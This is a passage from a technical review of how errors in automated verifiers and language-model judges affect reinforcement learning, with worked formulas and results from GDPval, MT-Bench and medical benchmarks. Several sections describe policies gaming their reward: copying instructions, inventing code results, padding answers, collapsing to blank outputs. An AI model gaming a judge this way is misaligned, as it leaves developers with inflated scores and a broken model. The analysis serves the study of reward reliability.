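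Systematic false positives did much more harm. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every output then earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy plateaued. Accuracy also plateaued when the verifier accepted a word of assent. Both models finished these runs well above their starting accuracy, so the runs count as inside the trainable range, but they finished far below the accuracy reached with accurate rewards.

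The programming word caused a collapse. The models started writing code that was never run and then making up its result, instead of just adding the word to their usual working. The verifier rewarded this every time, so the models unlearned the arithmetic.

A verifier with a lower initial error rate can still produce worse models. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. It accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. Accepting near misses on only one side probably pushes the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate, which accepting them on both sides doesn't do.

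The delays, plateaus and collapses recurred across three random seeds, and the same pattern appeared with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, the experiments all used one narrow task and errors that the researchers designed. They show that the initial error rate can be a poor guide to the outcome, but not how often real judges have weaknesses like these.

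### Which triggers do damage

To find out why one trigger word caused a plateau and another caused a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They graded a sample of outputs with a perfect verifier, computed each output's advantage, and averaged the advantages of the outputs that contained the trigger. A negative value means outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than the others.

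One study listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's outputs before training. It trained a separate policy for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any output containing the phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern. With accurate rewards, the policy reaches about 0.9.

| Phrase the verifier accepts | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
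|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Announces a check of the answer | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| Describes adding a number | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase that went with bad answers led to collapse, and the policy ended up copying its instructions instead of solving the problem. A rarer phrase that went with bad answers faded, and the policy learned almost as well as with accurate rewards. Phrases that went with good answers spread whether or not they were common, and accuracy plateaued.

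Gupta and Joshi summarise this by writing that the damage follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't claim that their product predicts the damage, and the four runs don't fit that rule. The product for the first phrase is only about twice that for the second, but one policy was ruined and the other was nearly unharmed. The damage looks more like a threshold effect, in which a harmful phrase either becomes established early or disappears.

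The threshold also depends on the policy. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the programming word had no effect because the model never wrote it. The same verifier can therefore be safe for one policy and ruin training for another.

### How a feature in 2% of outputs can take over

An error this rare could come to dominate training. Suppose 2% of a policy's outputs have some feature, and the judge always accepts these outputs even though they are all bad. The judge grades all other outputs correctly, giving them an average reward of 0.6. An expert would agree with this judge on 98% of outputs.

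Suppose also that each training step multiplies the probability of each kind of output by exp(0.1 × its average reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out if we look at the odds, meaning the probability that an output has the feature divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each step multiplies the odds by

exp(0.1 × (1 − 0.6)) = exp(0.1 × 0.4) = 1.041

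The odds start at 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49, and have to reach 1 to 1 for the feature to appear in half of all outputs. The number of steps is

ln(49) / 0.04 = 3.89 / 0.04 ≈ 97

| Step | Outputs with the feature | Average reward from the judge | Outputs that are good | Agreement with the expert | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.61 | 59% | 98% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 13% | 0.65 | 52% | 87% | 0.73 |
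| 97 | 50% | 0.80 | 30% | 50% | 0.29 |
| 150 | 89% | 0.96 | 6% | 11% | 0.05 |

The judge is the same at every step, but its agreement with the expert falls from 98% to 11% because the policy writes more and more of the outputs that the judge grades wrongly.

J stays above zero throughout, so by Rad and colleagues' rule the policy should improve at every step, but it gets steadily worse. Their proof requires errors to be random, meaning that every bad output is equally likely to be accepted. Here, one kind of bad output is always accepted and every other kind is always rejected.

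Making the feature rarer at the start delays its spread only modestly, because its odds grow exponentially. A feature that starts in 0.1% of outputs instead of 2% reaches half of them in about 173 steps instead of 97. An expert who graded 200 outputs before training would have an 82% chance of never seeing it.

### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is any improvement in the other outputs. In real training, the judge also rewards the good ones among them, as much as it rewards outputs with the feature. If the policy learned to produce good outputs just as easily, both kinds would become more common at the same rate and replace the bad outputs, which earn nothing. The feature would then level off at 3.3% of outputs and do almost no harm.

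The outcome therefore depends on whether the feature is easier to learn than good work. It often will be, because the same phrase can earn the reward on every question and be reinforced each time, while a good answer to one question may help little with the next. But an easy task or a capable policy can make good work easier to learn, which may be why the rarer harmful phrase in the arithmetic experiment faded.

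The example also assumes that the judge accepts the feature every time. An error that the judge makes only some of the time is much less dangerous. With other outputs averaging 0.6, a feature accepted 80% of the time would need about 195 steps to reach half of all outputs, and one accepted 50% of the time would disappear. Egashira and colleagues found something similar when they made their triggers less reliable. With the programming word accepted 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit the word.

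The figure of 97 steps shouldn't be taken literally either. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cut it to about 45. The extra factor in Rad and colleagues' equation, which slows changes to rare outputs, would instead raise it to about 1,400. The direction of change is the same in each case, but with the slower growth a run might end long before the feature mattered.

A KL penalty also limits the feature's spread. Under the same kind of formula that El Mansouri and colleagues derived for random errors, the feature settles at about 4% of outputs with a penalty weight of 1 and appears in almost all of them with a weight of 0.1. With random errors, however, the lighter penalty made the noise nearly harmless. The right weight therefore depends on which kind of error the judge makes, and developers can't tell that from an error rate.

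### Wrong answers that the policy already tends to give

A wrong answer key is a more natural kind of systematic error than planted words, particularly when it contains the mistakes that the policy itself tends to make. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from a published set of mathematics problems whose answer key consisted of wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier researchers had trained the same model on this key and reported surprisingly good results.

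Zhu and Kang found that many of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checker had not recognised the same answer in a different form. They used GPT-5 Pro, a language model judge and manual checks to find these cases, then removed 16.4% of the set, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers. The earlier experiments had therefore included a good deal of accurate reward.

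When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong answers, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Yet its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers, because the wrong answers came from the model itself and were easy for it to produce. Its outputs also became less varied. With several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

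They also trained on a key of random integers, and this policy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. The random key did more harm than the key made from the policy's own mistakes, but going by J, it should have done less. Both keys reject every correct answer, so J equals minus the share of wrong answers they accept, which is close to zero for random integers and much larger for the policy's own mistakes. With the random key, the policy may have had almost nothing to learn from except a few accidental matches, each of which GRPO would magnify.

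The rate still mattered within one kind of error. As Zhu and Kang increased the share of problems with wrong answers from 10% to 100%, the average loss grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points, without the sudden collapse seen in the arithmetic runs. Many developers would accept a loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key is wrong.

Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by people. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and found that 372 of the reference queries (62%) needed correcting. Five models, ranging from 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original queries than on the corrected ones. These losses are large, but the high error rate could explain them. Without a run on the same number of random errors, the experiment can't show that the kind of error caused them.

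A judge that shares the policy's misconceptions would approve the mistakes the policy makes most often. Shared misconceptions seem likely when both come from the same family of models. Using several judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

### What a correction for error rates can and cannot do

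If only the rate of errors mattered, a developer could measure the rates and correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed two ways to do so in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi credit them with measuring the error rates of the language model verifier described earlier.

Their backward correction replaces each reward *r* with

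(r − FPR) / J

For that verifier, FPR is 0.336, FNR is 0.162 and J is 0.502, so an accepted output gets a reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. A good output, which the verifier accepts 83.8% of the time, averages 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1. A bad one averages 0.336 × 1.32 − 0.664 × 0.67 = 0. These are the rewards a perfect verifier would give. The correction becomes unstable when J is small, because it divides by J.

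The forward correction instead uses only the false negative rate (FNR). It weights an accepted output by FNR and a rejected one by FNR − 1, which keeps the average update pointing in the right direction. Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR during training by having a small language model re-examine a sample of the answers a rule-based checker rejected.

They trained four models on mathematics with different sources of reward. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across six tests. In the last column, the rule-based checker supplied the reward and the forward correction adjusted for its false negatives.

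| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model judge | Checker with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

The judge was a worse source of reward than the checker for every policy. That fits both views, since judges tend to have a lower J as well as more false positives. It is harder to explain under the first view why training on the judge left the Llama model worse than before. Under that view, this should happen only if J was below zero, but J was about 0.5 if this judge's error rates were similar to those above.

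In another test, Cai and colleagues varied the false negative rate by answer format, setting it at 5% for some formats and 45% for others, and kept the false positive rate at 20%. J was therefore between 0.35 and 0.75. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. With either correction, it rose to more than 31%, even though both corrections assume constant error rates.

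Part of the gain in the corrected runs may come from a change other than the correction by rate. Standard GRPO rescales rewards within a group in a way that would cancel the corrections, so Cai and colleagues apply them without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Neither correction can fix an exploitable error, because both use only the judge's verdict. In the 2% example, the judge gives the same verdict to an output with the feature as to a good one, so any correction that uses only the verdict gives them the same reward. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data in which half the answers were the policy's own mistakes. Even with the exact error rates, it did no better than ordinary GRPO. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against an exploitable false positive.

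### Accuracy as a rough guide

Better judges tend to train better policies. Gupta and Joshi report a result from VerifyBench, a benchmark by Yan and colleagues for judges that compare an answer with a reference. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

If half the benchmark's answers were correct and the judges made both kinds of error equally often, 81% accuracy would mean J = 0.62 and 92% would mean J = 0.84. A judge far better than chance therefore made a policy worse. This contradicts the first view but gives some support to using accuracy as a warning sign. The median agreement of 83% in medicine falls between the two figures, a range the result does not cover. Neither figure should serve as a general threshold, because both come from judges that had a reference answer,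 which a judge of open-ended advice does not have.

Other results in the survey weaken the link between a verifier's accuracy and the results of training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang and colleagues compared rule-based checkers with language model verifiers for mathematics. According to Egashira and colleagues' summary, the language models were more accurate on a fixed dataset but led to worse results after training because they were easier to exploit. With one fine-tuned verifier, the reward diverged from the true score near step 450. Another verifier was far more accurate than the rule-based checker it replaced, but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

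A judge's accuracy can also change when it grades a different model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The study didn't involve reinforcement learning, but a policy also becomes stronger during training, so an agreement rate measured on its early outputs may overstate how well the judge will grade its later ones.

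### Systematic errors that training did not exploit

The best evidence on the other side comes from tests in actual use. MBPP, the set of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, has about three tests per problem, and these let through some wrong programs. The same wrong program passes every time, so the error is systematic and doesn't average out. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this error affects a policy.

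Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems for 400 steps, using either the original tests or a newer set of about 105 tests per problem as the reward. Zhang ran each version five times and kept everything else the same. The main analyses were preregistered, including a margin of 1.5 points for deciding whether the weaker original tests did any real harm.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems, the policy trained on them finished only 0.20 points behind the other policy, and the upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, well inside the margin. The share of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat from the first steps of training. Zhang also tested two other model families, and the share stayed flat in one and fell in the other.

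Some of these "errors" were harmless, because a program can fail the newer tests without being wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 outputs counted as wrongly rewarded and judged 47.57% to be real mistakes. The policy was therefore rewarded for real bugs but didn't learn to produce more of them.

The reason may be that the accepted programs had little in common. In the largest group that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none showed signs of deliberate cheating. A mistake that gets past the tests for one problem usually doesn't work on the next, so training has no single habit to reinforce. By contrast, the word triggers in the arithmetic experiments worked on every problem.

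Zhang limits the conclusion to short runs with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might learn to exploit an error that these did not. But the result shows that "systematic" is too broad a description of the errors that matter in the second view. For an error to harm training, the policy must be able to trigger it across many questions, and more easily than it can improve its answers.

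Zhang also found that a quick check before training could predict where wrong rewards would later appear. For each problem, it counted how many of 16 outputs from the untrained model passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. The rank correlation between this count and the later wrong rewards was 0.80. For open-ended work, expert judgments would have to replace the newer tests, and the check would miss any feature that the policy hadn't yet produced.

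Language model judges seem more likely than test suites to have weaknesses that carry over from one question to another, because the same model grades everything with the same instructions. Gupta and Joshi describe several such weaknesses in judges of mathematics. Some judges accepted outputs containing only a stock opening or a punctuation mark, and in one training run 94% of the policy's outputs became a single empty phrase. They also cite a study that trained a policy against a judge with ten different random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly into blank outputs and within about 170 steps. The judge was the same in all ten runs, so measuring its error rate beforehand could not have shown which ones would collapse.

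## The view that agreement with experts does not give an error rate

On the third view, an agreement rate cannot be compared directly with the error rates in the training experiments. Converting one into the other requires knowing the share of good outputs and the experts' own error rate, and assumes that every output has a correct verdict.

### The mix of good and bad outputs

Suppose for now that the experts are always right, and let *g* be the share of outputs that are good. The judge agrees with the experts when it accepts a good output or rejects a bad one, so the agreement rate is

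a = g × (1 − FNR) + (1 − g) × (1 − FPR)

J gives the two kinds of error equal weight, but the agreement rate weights them by how common good and bad outputs are. If 80% of outputs are good, the judge's treatment of bad ones makes up only a fifth of the agreement rate. These three hypothetical judges all agree with the experts on 83% of such outputs:

| Judge | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Agreement | Kappa | J |
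|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 65% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Equally accurate on both | 83% | 17% | 83% | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Strict | 80% | 5% | 83% | 0.59 | 0.75 |

By the 1/J² rule, the lenient judge needs almost five times as many graded outputs as the second judge, even if all its errors are random. The full range of J possible at 83% agreement is wider. It runs from 0.15 to 0.79 when 80% of outputs are good, and from −0.08 to 0.81 when 90% are good. A negative J means the judge is worse than chance.

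If exactly half the outputs are good, the agreement rate *a* is the average of the judge's accuracy on good outputs and its accuracy on bad ones, so J = 2a − 1 however the errors divide between them. A balanced test set is therefore much more informative than a natural sample in which most outputs are good. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, validated its judges on a sample spread evenly across score bands because most of its natural scores were near the top. It describes this as a more stringent test than ordinary use.

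### When kappa equals J

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it might seem to solve the problem. Let *m* be the share of outputs that the judge accepts:

m = g × (1 − FNR) + (1 − g) × FPR

The judge and the experts both accept a share g × (1 − FNR) of the outputs, and by chance they would both accept g × m. The difference is g(1 − g)J. The outputs that both reject exceed chance by the same amount, so the observed agreement is 2g(1 − g)J above the chance level. Dividing by 1 minus the chance level gives

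κ = 2g(1 − g)J / (g + m − 2gm)

The denominator equals 2g(1 − g), and kappa therefore equals J, when the judge accepts the same share of outputs as the experts (m = g) or when half the outputs are good (g = 1/2). Kappa is also zero whenever J is zero. Otherwise, when most outputs are good, kappa is higher than J for a judge that accepts too many outputs and lower for one that accepts too few, as in the table. When most outputs are bad, the reverse holds.

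*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate all three measures for a real judge. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and the researchers compared its verdicts with reference labels. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives 92.7% agreement, a kappa of 0.85 and a J of 0.84. Kappa and J are almost equal because the set was nearly balanced. If only 10% of the pairs had been similar, the same judge would have had 95.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.78, with J still at 0.84.

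Researchers who use judges to estimate how good a model is already work with the two error rates instead of agreement. The definition of *m* above is the same as m = FPR + J × g, and solving for *g* gives

g = (m − FPR) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. Both *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimate the error rates from human-labeled outputs and then apply the estimator. Like Cai and colleagues' backward correction, it becomes unstable when J is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

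In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that handled customer transactions caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It reported no failures in one batch, and the paper concludes that, without human labels, such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate.

### Correcting for the experts' own mistakes

Experts make mistakes too, and some of a judge's disagreements with them are cases where the judge is right. A simple model shows how much this matters. Take pairs of outputs in which one is truly better, with the better one equally likely to come first or second. The judge picks the better output with probability *q* and an expert does so with probability *h*. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

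a = qh + (1 − q)(1 − h)

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2q − 1)(2h − 1)

For two equally accurate experts, the agreement rate *e* follows the same rule with *h* in place of *q*:

2e − 1 = (2h − 1)²

In this model J is 2q − 1, so the two agreement rates together give

J = (2a − 1) / √(2e − 1)

Treating experts as infallible therefore makes a judge look worse than it is. On balanced items, the earlier estimate of 0.66 for the median medical judge would rise to 0.80 if physicians agreed with each other only as often as the two eye doctors did (83.8%).

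A similar formula works on unbalanced sets if the judge and the experts both accept the same share of outputs as is truly acceptable. J is the judge–expert kappa divided by the square root of the expert–expert kappa. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests language models for undesirable behaviour, a judge and human annotators agreed on 86.7% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76. That gives J = 0.71/√0.76 = 0.81.

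The correction becomes unreliable when experts agree with each other only slightly more often than chance. If two experts agree on 52% of balanced pairs, the divisor is √0.04 = 0.2, and a one-percentage-point change in judge–expert agreement moves the estimate of J by 0.1.

### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of these formulas because it reports both agreement rates for professional work. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons for 220 published tasks, except 12 that it considered unsuitable for automated grading. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts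 agreed with each other 70.8%.

With these figures, 2a − 1 is 0.314 and 2e − 1 is 0.416, whose square root is 0.645. The formula gives

J = 0.314 / 0.645 = 0.49

so the grader would pick the better work about 74% of the time and an expert about 82%. Patwardhan and colleagues emphasise that the grader is within five percentage points of expert–expert agreement. But a perfect grader would agree with these experts as often as they are right, which is 82% of the time. Measured against that, the grader is more than 16 points short.

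Ties complicate the estimate. The benchmark scores a verdict as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is and 0.5 for a tie, and defines agreement as 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. A tie and a clear preference count as half an agreement, which fits the formula, but two ties count as a full agreement, which inflates measured agreement. If both graders in every pair called a tie on 5% of comparisons, correcting for this inflation would lower J to 0.44. If only pairs of experts did so, the correction would raise J to 0.52.

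How often each side wins matters more. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 39%. Ignoring ties, two graders who each chose GPT-4o's version at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. Suppose the grader, the experts and the true ranking all favoured the model in 30% of cases, roughly the average for the four OpenAI models with published win rates. Chance agreement would then be 58%, the two kappas would be 0.18 and 0.30, and J would be 0.18/√0.30 = 0.33. The 0.49 estimate depends instead on assuming that each grader is equally accurate whichever side deserves to win. Under that assumption, a policy needs about four times as many samples as with a perfect judge, compared with about nine times under the 30% assumption.

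Patwardhan and colleagues do not report kappa because, they say, standard measures are less directly applicable to ordered scores with ties. But weighted kappa and the ordinal form of Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, handle such scores, and either would have narrowed the range.

Even a precise J for this grader would apply only to comparisons between a model's work and a human's. In training, the judge has to compare several outputs of the same policy, which are probably closer in quality. Both agreement rates were higher for weak models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. The grader also agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own responses.

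The outputs and the graders have since changed. On the 2026 conference poster for *GDPval*, the best model wins or ties about 74% of its comparisons with professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but compares models with each other and converts the results into Elo ratings. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, this evaluation replaced its single model judge with a rotating panel of three in June 2026. The 65.7% figure can't be applied to the new panel, which judges different comparisons.

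### Expert–expert agreement as a benchmark

The practice of comparing a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other owes much to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of first-turn comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 81%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong judge could approximate human preferences at scale.

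A judge can agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other, because the expert–expert rate includes the errors of two people. In the model above, this happens whenever the judge is more accurate than the average expert. Applied to the MT-Bench figures, the model gives an accuracy of about 94% for GPT-4 and 89% for the labellers. Zheng and colleagues were aware of this and named a different upper limit, the rate at which a person agrees with the majority of people, which they measured at 90%. This is close to the 89% that the formula predicts, although including a person's own vote in the majority raises the measured figure.

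The test shows that GPT-4 could stand in for a randomly chosen labeller for ranking these six models. It gives less evidence about whether GPT-4's verdicts would be safe as rewards. Leaving out ties removed 36% of the votes that compared GPT-4 with people, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With those votes included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on both turns, while people agreed with each other 63% of the time on the first turn and 67% on the second. Counting ties as correct can also inflate measured agreement. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), doing so raised it to as much as 92.6%.

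With ties excluded, agreement ranged from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models of very different quality. The 70% figure is closer to training conditions, but it can't be converted into J because there is no figure for agreement between experts on the same pairs.

In the same paper, Claude-v1 and GPT-4 both agreed with people on 85% of first-turn votes without ties, but they had different weaknesses. The researchers padded 23 answers containing lists by adding a reworded copy of each answer's own list. Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%. Claude-v1's agreement rate was lower when ties counted (54%), but a developer could not have learned from either figure that padding a list could fool Claude-v1. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, but in only 3 when the researchers gave it a reference answer.

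The inference from MT-Bench is still common. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that its judges' kappas with human labels, from 0.77 to 0.84, were within the range found between pairs of experts, and concludes that this supports using the judges at scale. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) makes the comparison a statistical test by measuring how many standard deviations a judge's average kappa is from the average among three people. In one illustration, a judge with a kappa of 0.79 passes with a score of −0.8. A judge can pass more easily when the three people agree with each other less evenly, because the standard deviation is larger.

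Some comparisons also use different numbers of raters on each side. In *M-GATE*, the average of three judges correlated with the average of three people at 0.78, while two individual people correlated at about 0.71. Averaging removes some of each rater's random error, which raises the correlation. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the averages of two separate groups of three such people should correlate at 3 × 0.71 / (1 + 2 × 0.71) = 0.88. The judges' 0.78 is slightly above the correlation between two individuals but well below the one expected between two groups of three.

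### Errors that judges and experts share

The correction for expert mistakes assumes that judges and experts err independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree on some wrong verdicts, and the formula will overestimate the judge's accuracy.

Differences in difficulty alone can cause this. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and on the other half everyone guesses. The judge and the experts are each right 75% of the time, so the judge's J is 0.5. But any two raters also agree 75% of the time, so the formula estimates J as 0.5/√0.5 = 0.71.

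A shared bias has a similar effect. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the worse output is more polished, and both the judge and the experts always choose it. On the remaining pairs, experts are right 90% of the time and the judge 80%, and all their errors are independent. The judge's overall accuracy is 72%, so J is 0.44. The judge agrees with experts on 76.6% of pairs and experts agree with each other on 83.8%, so the formula gives an estimate of 0.65 for J.

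If only the experts had this bias, the formula would underestimate J. For a judge that was right 80% of the time on every pair, it would give 0.45 when the true J was 0.60. The estimate is too high when the judge shares enough of the experts' mistakes, which is plausible for judges that learned from human preferences. A policy could also learn to exploit a shared taste for polish, and the same experts would not catch this in an evaluation because they would reward polish too.

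MT-Bench allows a rough check of whether different judges make the same mistakes. The formula gives both GPT-4 and Claude-v1 a J of 0.89 on votes without ties. If their errors were independent, they would agree with each other about 90% of the time, but they agreed on 94%. The check is rough because each figure covers only the votes on which both sides expressed a preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also warns against treating agreement among models as agreement with people. On questions about culture, five judges' agreement with people was 88% of people's agreement with each other for task quality, but only 58% and 66% for two more subjective criteria. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for a second expert in these formulas.

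### When there may be no correct verdict

All of these conversions count a disagreement between experts as a mistake by one of them, but two lawyers can prefer different memos because one values caution and the other brevity. Agreement rates don't distinguish mistakes from differences in values. If 70% of experts prefer memo A and 30% prefer memo B because their values differ, two experts chosen at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The rate is also 58% if experts share one standard but independently misapply it 30% of the time.

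MT-Bench has some evidence that people disagree with GPT-4 both because they make mistakes and because either verdict can be reasonable. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. In the remaining 41%, they accepted the opposite verdict as reasonable but kept their own. The 34% may overstate how many votes were mistakes, since some people may have deferred to a persuasive explanation.

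One response is to make the average expert the target. An output's quality is then the share of experts who would approve it, and disagreement among a few experts is sampling noise around that share. Under this definition, a judge has a meaningful error rate, and a reward that rises with the share still trains the policy toward outputs that more experts would approve.

However, the policy would not reproduce the experts' range of views. If 60% of experts approve of cautious advice and 40% approve of direct advice, cautious advice earns more reward on average, so without a penalty or some other restraint the policy moves towards giving it every time rather than 60% of the time. A judge that narrows the range in this way can even score higher on measured agreement. *ACORN* (2024), a study of how people and models rate explanations, replaced a randomly chosen human rater with a language model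 and measured agreement again. It interprets a rise in agreement as a sign of the model's bias towards the majority, and notes that disagreement among people is not necessarily noise.

The other response is that such outputs have no single correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that an item can have several correct ratings, because the criteria are ambiguous or because raters disagree on principle. Reducing these ratings to one "correct" label can change which judge looks best and the conclusions about the models it grades.

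Suppose that on 40% of pairs neither output is better and everyone chooses at random, while on the other 60% everyone is right. The judge then agrees with experts 80% of the time, as experts do with each other, and the formula gives J = 0.6/√0.6 = 0.77, even though the judge makes no mistakes on pairs that have a correct verdict. A judge with a consistent preference on the pairs where neither output is better would have the same agreement rate, but the policy would learn that preference as if it reflected quality.

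If the target is undefined, the trainable range is undefined too, because a second panel of experts with different values could disagree with the first about whether training improved the outputs. This problem arises only where experts' standards differ. An invented citation is a fault in a legal memo whether the lawyer values caution or brevity, and a developer can still measure how often a judge accepts one.

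## Medicine: how often judges agree with physicians

A patient's record can settle some medical verdicts, such as whether a discharge summary gives the right dose. Deciding whether a diagnosis is well reasoned or advice is safe takes clinical judgement, and physicians often disagree. Language model judges generally agree with physicians more often on documentation than on diagnosis, treatment and safety, but there are exceptions in both directions.

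### What two reviews of the evidence found

Li and colleagues found a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies, with a range of 66% to 96%. The highest figure is from MedGUIDE, where four models together scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. The lowest is from a task in which GPT-5.2 labelled the match between a biomedical term and a standard concept as correct, too broad, too narrow or wrong. If the four labels were equally common, two raters would agree by chance 25% of the time, compared with 50% for two equally common labels. Agreement of 66% would therefore mean a kappa of about 0.55 on this task, but 0.32 on a balanced yes-or-no question.

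The choice of experts can matter as much as the task. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first measure is very generous. If the verdicts are yes or no, a judge matches at least one expert whenever the experts disagree, so a coin flip would score 83% if they disagreed on two-thirds of the items.

Ten studies reported Cohen's kappa, with values from 0.59 to 0.88 and a median of 0.78. If the judges accepted about as many outputs as the experts did, J equals kappa, before any correction for the experts' own mistakes. The lowest value comes from Yao and colleagues, whose judge had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on material that included discharge summaries. With two labels, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60 even on a perfectly balanced set, so the gap between agreement and kappa doesn't show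 that one rating dominated, although Li and colleagues cite it as an example of this. If the study used two labels, J was about 0.6.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies and compares tasks by how structured they are. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning.

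These ranges mix different measures. The ends of the last range match an intraclass correlation of 0.47 from one benchmark and a macro F1 of 0.706 from another, and neither is the share of items on which judges and experts agree. Elsewhere, the same review gives a range of 0.47 to 0.90 for agreement on diagnostic reasoning. Judges probably agree with experts more on documentation, but the ranges don't show by how much.

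Few of the 49 studies looked for weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found no bias testing in 36 of them. One study tested whether its judge favoured longer answers, and none tested whether formatting affected the judge's verdicts. Thirteen of the 49 studies had no human experts to compare the judge with, and the median number of experts in the rest was three.

### Documentation and extraction

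In the largest test of factual checking in the review by Li and colleagues, the judge and the experts agreed on 89% of 13,290 statements from narratives of hospital stays. Estimating J would also require knowing how many of the statements were wrong. If 90% were accurate, J could be anywhere from about zero, for a judge that almost never caught a wrong statement, to 0.88.

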